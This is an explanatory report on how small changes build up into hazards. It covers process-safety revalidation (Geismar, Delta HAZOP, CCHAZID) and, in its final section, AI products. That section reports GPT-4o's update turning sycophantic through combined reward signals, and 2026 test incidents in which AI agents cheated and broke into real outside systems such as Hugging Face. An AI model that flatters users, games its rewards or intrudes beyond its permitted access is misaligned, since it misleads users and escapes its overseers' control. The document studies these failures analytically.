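OSHA's draft rule required companies to carry out every recommendation, but industry objected that teams need the freedom to make suggestions that turn out to be wrong. The final rule instead requires a company to "resolve" each recommendation and document how, which allows it to reject or alter one for stated reasons. OSHA expected companies to finish most of the resulting work within one or two years.

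In Europe, the Seveso III Directive and Britain's COMAH regulations require sites with the larger quantities of dangerous substances to review their safety reports at least every five years, and sooner after a major accident or when new facts or technical knowledge justify it. Neither law prescribes a HAZOP, so a company can review its report without sending a team through the drawings section by section. A recent report can also be wrong. BP had revised its safety report for Grangemouth well under five years before the fire there in June 2000.

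### Updating a study or redoing it

CCPS published a book on revalidation in 2001 and a second edition in 2022. *Revalidating a Hierarchy of Hazard Controls Analysis*, a conference poster, lists the steps. The company evaluates the previous study and what has happened at the plant since, then chooses an approach, holds the meetings and documents the results.

*Guidelines for revalidating a process hazard analysis*, the CCPS book, covers several sources of evidence about the years since the last analysis: MOC and pre-start-up records, incident reports, maintenance records, audits, and organisational changes that never went through MOC. The team also needs current drawings and operating procedures, and the status of earlier recommendations. Somebody has to walk along the pipework with the drawings before the meetings, because even a newly issued drawing can be wrong.

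In an update, the team keeps the old study and revises the parts that changes or incidents have affected. In a redo, it analyses the process again from the beginning. The two approaches are likely to find different problems:

| Problem | Update | Redo |
|---|---|---|
| Two recorded changes that are dangerous together | Likely to find it if the team reads the files together | May find it, but the team may not know what has changed |
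| A hazard the first team overlooked | Likely to miss it | Has a better chance |
| A change nobody recorded | Needs a clue from operators, incidents or maintenance records | Needs a checked drawing or a member who knows |
| A safeguard that exists only on paper | Misses it unless someone inspects the plant | Misses it unless someone inspects the plant |

In the earlier control-valve example, a team updating the PHA could put the files on the higher pressure and the larger trim side by side, recalculate the flow and find that the relief valve was too small. If the original team had never considered the control valve failing open, a redo would be more likely than an update to reveal the hazard. But even a redo would miss the undersized relief valve if the team accepted the old relief calculation.

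*A Work Process for Revalidating LOPAs and Other Risk Analyses* recommends focusing on changes that MOC reviewers may not have recognised or fully addressed, including changes in the nearby population. This is useful, but a team cannot do it by reading MOC files alone.

### The valves at Williams Geismar

On 13 June 2013 a heat exchanger exploded at the Williams olefins plant in Geismar, Louisiana. Two employees died, and 167 people reported injuries, nearly all of them contractors working on an expansion project. CSB's *Williams Geismar Olefins Plant Reboiler Rupture and Fire* (2016) traces the cause to valves that the company had installed 12 years earlier. The company conducted three PHAs between the installation and the explosion.

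The exchanger was one of two reboilers that heated a distillation column, which separated propylene from propane. Hot water flowed through each reboiler's tubes and boiled the propane mixture in the surrounding shell. The 1967 design had no valves between the reboilers and the column, so the relief valves on top of the column protected the reboilers too. But oily deposits from the water gradually fouled the tubes, and Williams had to stop the column to clean them. It worked out that the column could run on one reboiler, and early in 2001 it fitted valves so that staff could clean one while the other ran. Closing a reboiler's valves cut it off from the relief valves on the column and left it with no relief protection.

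Williams fitted the valves during a shutdown that ended on 20 February. It had done the pre-start-up review on 1 February, but did not begin the MOC review until 2 March, when the unit was already running. Six departments answered a checklist passed from desk to desk, and the company approved the change on 6 April. The reviewers indicated that the valves did not need to be locked open, existing procedures were adequate and the change did not require a PHA. The procedure they relied on dated from 1996 and was based on the process fluid being inside the tubes, but in these reboilers it was outside them. On the start-up form, the reviewers left blank the questions about hazard analysis, operator training and whether the relief valves had an open path.

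Later reviewers examined the same equipment several times. They considered using car seals, which lock a valve open or closed to prevent unauthorised people from moving it.

| Date | What the reviewers or staff found | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 PHA | Closing the valves would cause a minor process upset, and the drawing did not show them | The team recommended correcting the drawing |
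| 2006 PHA | The reboilers might not have enough relief protection | The team recommended considering locking open at least one valve on each |
| 2008 relief study | The reboilers had no overpressure protection unless the valves were locked open | Williams relied on the 2006 recommendation and created no new action |
| January 2010 | Williams recorded the 2006 recommendation as complete | Only the running reboiler had a valve locked open |
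| 2011 PHA | The records showed car seals on both reboilers, and the team called overpressure "improbable" | The team recommended showing the seals on the drawing |
| May 2012 | The car seal list required a seal only on the reboiler in service | A records coordinator noted this on the drawing, and Williams closed the recommendation |

Reboiler B had been on standby since February 2012. Staff believed it contained nitrogen, but liquid propane had got in through a valve that either leaked or had been opened by mistake. On the morning of the explosion, a supervisor was investigating a fall in the water flow and probably opened the hot-water valves on Reboiler B. The propane expanded in the closed shell. About three minutes later the shell burst at a pressure of at least 674 psi, more than twice its permitted maximum of 300 psi.

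### A hazard found but not removed

The 2006 revalidation found a hazard that the MOC review, the start-up review and the 2001 PHA had all missed. But the facilitator, an outside contractor, wrongly believed that both reboilers ran at the same time. If they had, locking their valves open would have been straightforward. Doing so for a standby reboiler meant leaving the shell full of propane, which was unusual, and CSB thinks this probably contributed to the misunderstanding about which valves to lock.

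Relief valves on the reboilers, which Williams added after the accident, would have been harder to install incorrectly. They are also more reliable than car seals. CSB cites generic CCPS figures in which a car seal fails one time in ten and a relief valve one time in a hundred. So even if Williams had fully carried out the car-seal recommendation, the expected accident frequency would have been about ten times as high as with relief valves.

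The 2011 team relied on the company's tracking system for the car seals and did not inspect them. Starting from the previous study made this mistake easy, but a team redoing the PHA from the same records could have made it too. The note that the coordinator added to the drawing in 2012 correctly recorded that the protection was missing, but nobody recognised what that meant.

Williams had also installed the car seal without an MOC or start-up review, and could have found through either one that the standby reboiler had no car seal. After the accident, Williams began linking MOC and start-up review records to its tracking system before closing a recommendation, and checking drawings against the equipment in the field before each PHA. CSB also asked for an independent expert to assess the plant's safety programmes at least every three years, and accepted the company's response in June 2017,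 according to its *Status Change Summary* (2017).

Geismar is better evidence about whether revalidation corrects one bad change than about whether it detects many small ones. A single modification created the hazard, and an incomplete repair and an unchecked record then hid it. A hazard spread over ten modifications would probably be harder to find, because no single valve would draw the team's attention. The case also cannot show how often revalidation succeeds, because the CSB investigates accidents, not plants where a team found a hazard and the company removed it.

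### Delta HAZOP

Even a careful team may find little if it asks the same questions every five years. Kenny (2019), in *HAZOP Revalidation and Focus on Major Accident Hazards*, reports that repeated HAZOPs of several common refinery units at ExxonMobil found substantially fewer medium and higher risks each time. He says this is because the earlier studies dealt with the larger risks, but a method that misses certain hazards would also find fewer risks each time, and those hazards would remain.

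Kenny, who worked at the company's Fawley site in England, proposed alternating full HAZOPs with a "Delta HAZOP", which examines what has changed since the last study. The Delta HAZOP has the same aim as the Energy Institute's CCHAZID workshop. A unit qualifies for one only if it has had at least two HAZOPs, the company has resolved essentially all their findings, and every modification since has gone through MOC.

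The team then looks for changes both in the MOC files and outside them. It compares years of data on feed, flow and temperature with the plant's operating limits, and checks whether the relief system is still large enough. It counts how often safety devices failed and how often they had to act. It also considers how approved changes might interact, and looks for temporary changes that have stayed open too long.

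One Fawley study examined towers whose relief valves discharged to the atmosphere, like the tower at Texas City. An earlier assessment had rated the risk of overfilling them as low, but the team noticed many near-miss reports about high-level alarms. On the worst tower, the alarm had gone off 14 times since that assessment, a sharp increase on previous years. Problems with the steam supply were now shutting the unit down two or three times a year, and the liquid could rise too high during the restarts.

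The alarm was also less useful than the assessment had assumed. It sat within the range of the ordinary level instrument, so operators might get used to hearing it. Technicians had once tested it several times a year but now tested it every three or four years. If "several" meant three, then by the testing rule given earlier, the alarm had become about ten times as likely to have failed unnoticed. However, this instrument had a good record, with one failure reported since 2007.

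The team concluded that the additional restarts had made the hazard about ten times as frequent, and it no longer counted on operators to respond to the alarm during a restart. It raised the rating to medium for all eight similar towers. The plant now needed the safeguard more often, but no equipment had changed in a way that would prompt an MOC review. The previous HAZOP had already identified the hazard.

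Fawley's first two Delta HAZOPs produced about half as many comments as expected from a full HAZOP, but they identified more significant risks. Kenny says the method halves meeting time, although preparation takes longer. The evidence is limited to the company's own results and a comparison between similar units. To measure what each method misses, two independent teams would have to study the same unit, one with each method.

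Kenny acknowledges that a Delta HAZOP does not find hazards that the previous team overlooked, so he alternates it with the full study. A Delta HAZOP might also have failed at Geismar. On paper, Williams had resolved the 2006 finding, and the missing MOC review for the car seal would have disqualified the unit only if somebody had noticed it. But the method requires the team to verify that earlier solutions still control the more serious risks, and a visit to the reboilers would have shown that those solutions did not.

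ExxonMobil later offered the Delta HAZOP technique to the IChemE Safety Centre, which wrote guidance on it with a working group of 25 people, according to The Chemical Engineer's *Delta Force*. The centre warns that a Delta HAZOP does not meet the international standard's definition of a HAZOP, and advises companies to check whether local law accepts it in place of a full study.

### Is five years the right interval?

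OSHA gave two reasons for choosing five years. Many processes run for a long time without changing, and where a process does change, other parts of the rule, including MOC, protect workers in the meantime. Most companies and trade associations that commented on the interval agreed with it. Some, including Pennzoil and the American Petroleum Institute, agreed on the understanding that they would not have to do a complete new study each time. OSHA cited no comparison of accident rates at different intervals to support its choice.

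The first reason does not apply to a plant that engineers modify every month. The second is partly circular, because OSHA relied on MOC to cover the years between revalidations, while revalidation is supposed to find what MOC missed. Kenny's findings at Fawley offer some support for OSHA's position. Going back over formal MOC reviews revealed little new risk, and Kenny concluded that plants with a mature system manage known changes well. At Geismar, however, the MOC review missed the hazard.

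A simple calculation shows how the interval compares in importance with the quality of the study. Suppose that a hazardous change can happen at any time between revalidations, which are T years apart, and that each revalidation has an independent probability p of finding it. The first study comes after T/2 years on average, and each failure to find the hazard adds another T years:

average time until discovery = T/2 + T(1 − p)/p

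If a five-yearly study has an even chance of finding the hazard, the average time to discovery is 7.5 years. Halving the interval reduces this to 3.75 years, while keeping the interval at five years and raising the chance of discovery to 90% reduces it to about 3.1. These probabilities are invented, and the formula underestimates the delay when studies are poor, because a team that starts from the previous study is likely to repeat its mistakes. The formula also leaves out the time the company takes to remove the hazard, which mattered most at Geismar.

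A shorter interval would have made little difference at Williams. The first PHA took place the same year as the modification, and more than six years passed between the 2006 finding and the explosion. Someone needed to inspect two valves, which would have taken minutes. At Fawley, staff could have counted alarms and restarts every month without waiting for a HAZOP.

Five years is a maximum, so a company can revalidate sooner if a unit changes quickly. It could bring the next study forward once a unit, or any one safeguard, has been modified a set number of times. For a major rebuild, Kenny advises considering a full HAZOP of the unit, because the modifications may interact with one another and with equipment upstream and downstream.

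## Can a review be designed to find creeping change?

A team revalidating a hazard analysis works mainly from drawings, records and the previous study, so it can easily miss a change that those documents don't show. CCHAZID, the workshop that HSE's laboratory developed for the Energy Institute after KP4, relies more on what people at the site know. It is meant to uncover what a company has overlooked but should be aware of.

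### A one-day workshop

The workshop resembles an ordinary HAZID, with keywords to prompt discussion and a scribe to record the follow-up work. The keywords cover equipment and infrastructure, process conditions, the workforce and organisation, and ageing plant. Goff and Holroyd found that a keyword was enough to start discussion of some kinds of change, but others needed a question, which they worded as openly as possible.

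The Energy Institute recommends about a day for a CCHAZID study, while updating a HAZOP typically takes several days or weeks. CCHAZID is faster because participants only screen for neglected areas and leave specialists to examine them later, so it cannot replace a HAZOP. A company can hold a workshop as part of its regular reviews, or sooner if changes are accumulating or an incident investigation suggests a problem.

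The team includes engineers, managers who know the site's future plans, and operations and maintenance staff who know how the equipment actually behaves. This mixture can make people reluctant to speak. For example, an operator may have to admit in front of a manager to working around a faulty alarm. Goff and Holroyd therefore consider ground rules and assurances of confidentiality crucial, and say nobody should suffer for raising an uncomfortable issue. They also recommend a chair with some independence, perhaps from another part of the company. Confidentiality may be hard to maintain at a small site, where colleagues can often guess who raised a problem.

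### The three Centrica trials

The laboratory tried the method at three sites belonging to the British energy company Centrica.

| Site | Time spent | What the trial revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Gas-fired power station, fairly simple and little changed | Half a day on the whole site and half a day on its steam dump, which handles surplus steam | The steam dump was ageing and now ran more often than its designers had intended |
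| Onshore gas terminal, complicated and extensively changed | One day on a single section | Recent changes made to solve some problems had caused others, although the site had just updated its HAZOP |
| Offshore gas storage facility, moderately complicated | One day on the whole site | A superintendent from offshore, who attended only the afternoon, knew things that nobody else in the room did |

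Besides the stalled study and the missing rules for overriding trips, the trials revealed outdated drawings and a new design that nobody had checked for human factors. Goff and Holroyd do not say how serious these problems were. Some may not have been creeping changes, since a company could have lacked override rules from the start. The steam dump is a clearer example of creeping change, because the station's operation had changed while the equipment stayed the same.

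In the first two trials, participants scored some problems for frequency and consequence, and multiplied the scores to rank the risks. The laboratory dropped the scoring before the third trial because it had added little value. Goff and Holroyd do not explain why it added so little, but the risk from a stalled study is hard to estimate before anyone knows what the study would have found. The scribe still gave each action a high, medium or low priority.

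The discussions were most useful when they covered a whole site or a large section of plant, where many changes could have built up. For a single piece of equipment, Goff and Holroyd suggest discussing the site and organisation first. Larger groups brought in more points of view but tended to split into several conversations at once.

### E.ON's version

E.ON runs many small generating sites as well as large ones. To choose where to try its version first, it considered the hazards at each site and the number of past modifications and incidents. It also asked operators and site managers where they thought small changes might have built up.

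Holroyd and colleagues explain that E.ON wrote two templates because one regional team often runs several of the small sites. The organisational template has prompts about contractors, training, responsibilities and whether it has become harder to get things done. The site template has questions such as whether leaks are increasing, what proportion of alarms people ignore and whether inspection intervals have changed. A large site with its own team would need only one template.

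One change the pilot uncovered was to a heat detector in a boiler's fire system. Heat from the boiler's normal operation kept setting it off, so staff moved it farther away, to a position the manufacturer recommended based on experience at other customers' sites. This stopped the false trips, but the detector might now miss a real fire. Participants rated the danger to people as high and asked for an updated fire risk assessment and an independent study of whether the detector would work in its new position.

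The workshop covered changes from the previous five years, because E.ON thought people could remember that far back and few staff would have left. A five-year limit is reasonable for a moved detector but less suitable for slow trends. The Nimrod's fuel leaks rose fourfold over 23 years, and if they had grown at a steady percentage rate, they would have risen by only about 35% in five years. The first workshop at a site would also miss older changes, such as the removal of a valve at Grangemouth before 1986. To find these, participants would need long-term records as well as their own memories.

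E.ON plans to repeat the reviews every five years. It is also considering an annual questionnaire for operators and managers at high-risk sites, which would help it decide whether to hold a workshop early.

### Changes that already passed a review

The main limit of E.ON's version is that participants set aside any change that went through MOC, because the company audits that process. In the pilot, for example, they did not discuss an upgrade to the bund (a barrier that contains spills) around a heat and power unit.

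This saves time in a one-day workshop, and Kenny's results at Fawley lend it some support. But his teams also considered how approved changes might interact, which an audit of individual MOC files would not do. In the pressure vessel example, all four changes could pass such an audit.

Goff and Holroyd mention no such exclusion in the original method, and E.ON made an exception to it in its own pilot. The site template includes a question about whether there have been many changes and whether they are concentrated in one part of the system. Participants reported many changes to a boiler that recovers waste heat. All had gone through MOC, but the team still recommended revalidating the boiler's HAZOP to cover them together.

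The workshop can therefore draw attention to a cluster of approved changes, although another study has to work out their combined effect. A cluster on one boiler is easy to notice, but the four changes in the vessel example required no work on the vessel itself, so a list of its modifications might have been empty. To find them, the company would need to record which safeguards each approved change affects, then look at all the changes affecting the same safeguard or accident.

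A Delta HAZOP covers more of this, but it takes more preparation than CCHAZID and, according to the IChemE Safety Centre, needs a team with a lot of experience of the unit. A company could hold the quick CCHAZID workshop at every site and use a Delta HAZOP where approved changes have accumulated.

### A warning that came too late at Easington

An ordinary HAZOP can find creeping change too. *Creeping Change* (Berriman, 2019) describes an abnormally large flare at Centrica's Easington gas terminal in January 2018. One of the terminal's systems heated condensate, a liquid similar to petrol, to drive off light gases. The system originally ran continuously and sent the gases to a compressor. The site later disconnected the compressor, ran the system in batches and sent the gases to the flare. The gases flowed through an old production pipe, converted in 1995, which sloped back toward the process.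 Some of the vapour condensed in the pipe and collected at a low point.

Two fans cooled the vapour upstream so that most of the liquid would drop out before the vapour reached the pipe. Staff had isolated one fan for maintenance during a shutdown that ended three months before the event, and nobody had reconnected it. Investigators estimated that liquid built up in the pipe at 2 litres a day with both fans running and 9 with only one. They later drained about 3,900 litres. Three months at 9 litres a day would account for only about 800, so much of the liquid had probably been there longer, unless it arrived in the surge on the day of the event.

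On 17 January, during the fifth attempt to restart the system that day, a surge carried liquid into the flare. It produced a 20-metre flame and thick black smoke. All 102 people on site went to their muster points, and nobody was hurt.

A full HAZOP in 2017 had identified almost exactly this possibility and recommended a review of the pipe. The site aimed to complete that work within three months of the HAZOP report, and the event happened during those three months. The recommendation was one of 152, some of which were still open in early 2019. Finding hazards faster would not have helped much here, because the team had already found this one. The site needed to decide which recommendations were urgent, or stop using the system until it had dealt with the pipe.

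### Indicators between reviews

Companies can also look for signs of change every week or month. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics* (2015) defines 21 measurements that may show weakening protection before an accident. They include:

| Measurement | What a worsening trend could mean |
|---|---|
| Open MOC reviews on critical equipment, and their age | Staff are starting changes faster than they can finish the checks and paperwork |
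| Share of planned repairs to critical equipment completed on time | The company is getting used to running with faulty safeguards |
| Temporary operating procedures in use | People are making up for equipment that does not work |
| Number of times safeguards have to act | The plant is running closer to its limits than its designers assumed |
| Safeguards that fail when tested | Equipment is wearing out, or the design or maintenance is poor |

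The numbers are useful only if the company compares them with the assumptions in its hazard analysis. The centre's Delta HAZOP guidance gives the example of a safety device that acts once a month when the analysis assumed no more than once a year. One year's records would reveal that difference, but differences in the rate of rarer events take much longer to detect. Even at the higher upset rate in the vessel example, one every five years, the plant would have a 37% chance of going five years without an upset, so a clean record would prove very little.

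A count of failed tests can also hide a loss of protection. Suppose a site has 200 automatic trips and about four fail each year. If technicians test every trip annually, they find about four failures in 200 tests. If they switch to testing every two years, they still find about four failures a year, but in only 100 tests. The average number of broken trips at any moment has doubled from two to four. The percentage of failed tests would reveal the problem by rising from 2% to 4%. The IChemE Safety Centre recommends using this percentage when a company looks at one type of equipment.

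The number of open MOC reviews measures unfinished work, since a change leaves the count once staff close its file. A plant that promptly completes 50 modifications a year could therefore report the same number as one that makes none. A rising number may be a sign of improvement if staff have started reporting changes they used to ignore. To track how changes accumulate, a company also needs a running total of changes since the last full hazard study, ideally grouped by safeguard.

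The centre warns companies to be careful about linking these measurements to bonuses, since people may manipulate them. For example, managers could avoid recording a late inspection by moving its due date. Figures that nobody has manipulated can also mislead, because a long run without failures may mean that the tests are missing them.

Gyenes considers which of the 21 measurements might have warned of the Grangemouth fire and the *Herald of Free Enterprise* disaster, which is easier to judge after an accident than before one. She suggests that counting demands on safeguards would have revealed Grangemouth's frequent start-ups. But the centre's definition excludes pressure piping, and a start-up does not always trigger a safeguard, so the refinery would have needed a separate count of start-ups. She also links the ferry's new bow doors to the number of open MOC reviews, but that change never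 went through MOC, so the figure would not have included it.

### Evidence that the reviews work

The published evidence for CCHAZID consists of trials and the judgements of people who ran or took part in them. Holroyd and colleagues, who include an E.ON employee, report that the workshops improved communication between managers and operators, clarified responsibilities and encouraged people to question decisions. These benefits are plausible, but the paper makes no comparison with similar sites and does not count the hazards E.ON removed.

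No published study appears to show whether CCHAZID reduces accidents or finds more hazards than other methods. The closest evidence is Kenny's comparison of HAZOPs and Delta HAZOPs on similar units, but it concerns a different technique and counts findings, not accidents. Berriman says that Easington will use CCHAZID in future hazard studies, but does not say whether it was the gas terminal in the Centrica trials, so the 2018 flare is not evidence for or against the method.

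Major accidents are too rare for a few sites to show whether workshops prevent them, but a company with many sites could count changes that nobody had assessed, which are more common. It could hold workshops at half of its sites first, then send inspectors to all of them to look for such changes. It would need to choose the first half at random. E.ON chose its pilot site partly for its number of incidents, and a site chosen after several bad years will tend to have fewer incidents afterwards even if nobody does anything.

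## Have small changes to AI products added up to a hazard?

Companies also change AI products such as chatbots and coding assistants in small approved steps, often much faster than a refinery changes its equipment. They build most of these products around a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to write replies. Both the model and other parts of the product can change after launch.

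### What can change after launch

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine what the model writes. A company can leave the weights alone and still alter what the product does, as a hypothetical office assistant shows:

| Part | Example of a change | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Further training makes the replies friendlier | Developer |
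| System prompt, the standing instructions that precede each conversation | A new line tells the assistant to finish tasks without asking questions | Developer, or a business that builds on the model |
| Tools | The assistant can now send email | Developer or business |
| Permissions | It can now open shared files as well as the user's own | Developer, employer or user |
| Memory | It keeps facts from one conversation for use in later ones | Builds up through use |
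| Default settings | New users start with approval switched off | Developer |
| Surrounding software | A new filter blocks some actions | Developer |
| Users' own settings | Somebody clicks "don't ask again" | User |

As in a process plant, changes that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. Letting an AI assistant send email is fairly safe if the user approves each message, and letting it open shared files is fairly safe if nothing leaves the company. If the assistant can do both and the approval step is turned off, it could email a confidential file to an outsider.

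Autonomy here means how much the product does without a person's approval. It depends on permissions, defaults and users' habits as well as on the model, so it can increase without a new model.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest public case of changes that combined badly is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update, released on 24 and 25 April 2025, made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the effect, and the next day began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

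OpenAI often tests many small changes to training separately, combines them in one model and then evaluates that model for launch. Part of the training is reinforcement learning, in which software scores the model's replies and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. The scores come from several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe or popular with users.

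The April update included changes to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes "had looked beneficial individually" but together may have made the model sycophantic. OpenAI believed the changes had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

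A simplified example shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest reply 8 points and a flattering one 6, while some newer signals give the honest reply 5 and the flattering one 8. If the newer signals make up a share f of the total score, the results are:

honest reply = 8 − 3f

flattering reply = 6 + 2f

The flattering reply scores higher than the honest one once f exceeds 0.4. If three changes each add 0.15 to f, any one or two of them leave it below that threshold, but all three push it above. OpenAI did not publish its real weightings, and it describes only one of the changes as a new reward signal.

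OpenAI tested the combined result, unlike a plant that reviews each modification separately. Its standard evaluations generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares the results with the old one, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and launched the new version, which it later called the wrong decision.

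The Altona refinery likewise relied on tests that could not detect its contaminant. OpenAI's A/B test also shared a weakness with the training, because it was based partly on the same thumbs-up buttons. If users reward agreeable replies, such a test will tend to favour a model that has learned to be agreeable.

It is unclear how much of the sycophancy came from a combination of changes. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback, which points to a single cause. OpenAI could test this by training versions of the model that each leave out one change, but it has not published such a comparison. The changes also arrived in one release, so the case is better evidence that changes can interact than that their effects build up slowly. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May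 2024, and it does not say whether earlier ones had already made the model more sycophantic.

After the rollback, OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It promised to block launches over problems with deception, reliability or personality, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B results looked good. It also planned an optional early trial for volunteers, and said it would announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. These measures should help reviewers notice a bad release, but they do not include comparing a new version with one from several updates earlier, which might reveal more gradual change.

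### How users give agents more autonomy

Supervision can also weaken as people get used to a product. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked for this in millions of interactions with agents, which are AI systems that can use tools to take actions such as running code or sending messages. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied its programming agent, Claude Code, and requests from customers' own software, but could follow whole sessions only in Claude Code. In Claude Code, a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

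| Measurement in Claude Code | Earlier or newer users | Later or more experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with fully automatic approval | About 20%, for users with fewer than 50 sessions | Over 40%, by 750 sessions |
| Turns that users interrupted | 5%, at around 10 sessions | About 9% |
| Length of the longest turns (99.9th percentile) | Under 25 minutes, late September 2025 | Over 45 minutes, early January 2026 |
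| Length of the median turn | About 45 seconds | About 45 seconds |

The longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model, so better models were probably not the only cause of the growth. These turns got somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling. Anthropic suggests newer users and a return from holiday projects to narrower work tasks may explain the fall.

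The increase in automatic approval looks like drift, but it could have other causes. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default, so some users may have needed time to find the setting they preferred. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more willing to trust the agent from the start. Anthropic interprets the higher interruption rate as a sign that experienced users watch the work and step in when necessary. That is plausible, but the rate counts interruptions per turn, so it doesn't measure how closely users watch a turn that lasts 45 minutes.

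The risk also depends on what the agents were doing and how often it went wrong. In a sample of nearly a million actions by customers' agents, 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, though many of these may have been as minor as sending a routine email. Anthropic used Claude to classify the actions and could not always tell whether they were real or part of a test.

More autonomy can even reduce risk if the human approval it replaces was poor. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. In August the company began switching new sessions on several plans to "auto mode", in which an automated check allows or blocks each action. In October it announced that it would extend this default to most of its Claude apps.

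Before the August change, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, and the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

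On these figures, people missed 910 dangerous commands and the automated check missed 116. Auto mode would let more through only if agents attempted nearly eight times as many. That is a large margin, but people could erode some of it by giving agents longer unattended tasks, as Rasmussen expected them to do with added safety margins. The testers also had no projects of their own at stake, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

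Users had already been removing the approval step one rule at a time. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands to run without asking for approval, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Like temporary bypasses at a plant, these settings save time immediately and stay in place until somebody removes them. Auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules while it is on, so this change of default removed human approval but also restored some checks.

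### The 2026 incidents

In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Anthropic and Meta later said their models had also broken into real systems during testing. These incidents harmed security far more obviously than the GPT-4o update did, so it matters whether accumulated changes caused them.

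OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names several causes of the incident. Training had reinforced cheating, the agents rarely gave up on test tasks, some of which appeared impossible, and the isolated test environment depended on software with unknown flaws. OpenAI ran these tests without the safeguards it uses on its public products. It later found that the production system prompt and software could make the agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in a similar test. A team had also seen warning signs in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not know how significant those signs were.

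One part of OpenAI's account resembles creeping change in the narrow sense of unassessed change. Complex attempts to cheat became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and OpenAI identified that rise when it reviewed the records after the incident. OpenAI does not blame the incident on a series of approved changes.

Anthropic's four incidents had a simpler immediate cause. They all took place in tests built by the same outside partner, where a configuration error had left the internet accessible. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three of them in July, and the company found the fourth in August. The Office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, criticised Anthropic because the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months. The fourth dated from January, so it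 had gone undetected for longer.

The configuration error let the models reach outside systems, but it doesn't explain why they attacked them. In its September assessment, Anthropic also blamed recklessness and a tendency to explain away evidence that the systems were real. It found no single root cause for that tendency. A separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute cannot have had the same immediate cause, because the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

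Accumulated changes may still have contributed to the incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that by spring the company was producing training environments, the simulated tasks in which models learn, faster than it could vet them. The company also found problems caused by "messy code accumulating over time". In April it froze changes to these environments for about a month, rebuilt the review process and required each repaired environment to pass review again before further use. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults. Anthropic suspects that the faults it failed to remove contributed to the incidents, but it has not established how much.

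Anthropic's choice between two versions of Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious of the four incidents, is closer to a flawed MOC review. One version had trained on some early exercises meant to teach it appropriate limits. The version without them scored slightly worse on safety tests. Anthropic released that version because the difference was within the normal variation between training runs and employees found it much more usable. The company now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake.

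Accepting every difference within normal variation could hide a steady decline, just as increases in risk too small to detect can add up under the nuclear rule. However, Anthropic describes only one such decision.

### Normalization of deviance at AI companies

In a September 2026 paper, Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies are drifting in the way Vaughan described at NASA, and that the companies' safety reviews may not stop the drift because it happens through those reviews. They compare the companies with the organisations behind the Challenger disaster, the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019.

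The Boeing case comes closest to creeping change in software. A control program called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down, began as a minor system for rare situations. During development, Boeing gave it more authority and made it depend on a single sensor. Each change was assessed as acceptable. In both crashes, the program responded to faulty sensor data and the pilots could not override it.

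The first of the paper's four mechanisms is production pressure. Barkett and colleagues think competition between companies, and between the United States and China, forces people who want to delay a release to prove it is dangerous. The second mechanism is false assurance from past success. A company treats good test results and an uneventful launch as evidence that the next, more capable model will be safe.

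The third mechanism is structural secrecy, Vaughan's term for how dividing work between departments keeps safety information from the people who need it. The fourth is the erosion of independent oversight. AI companies write, carry out and enforce many of their own safety policies, and much of the expertise needed to check them is inside the same companies.

The paper cites the Hugging Face incident as an example of false assurance, but OpenAI's account fits structural secrecy better. One team saw the warning signs, but the people responsible for the response did not understand the importance of those signs. The incident happened during testing, not in a public product that had seemed safe until it failed.

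Barkett and colleagues admit that their evidence is consistent with drift but does not prove it. Resignations by safety researchers and revisions of safety policies could also occur in organisations that are learning under difficult conditions. Faults in AI systems are harder to measure than erosion on an O-ring, and AI companies discuss their risks more openly than NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage. The paper also treats companies and governments as largely alike, although their incentives differ.

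Some evidence counts against drift. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within days and tightened its launch rules, and Anthropic stopped changing its training environments for a month. These responses are encouraging but inconclusive, because companies in the shipping simulations also became more careful after a near miss and then drifted again.

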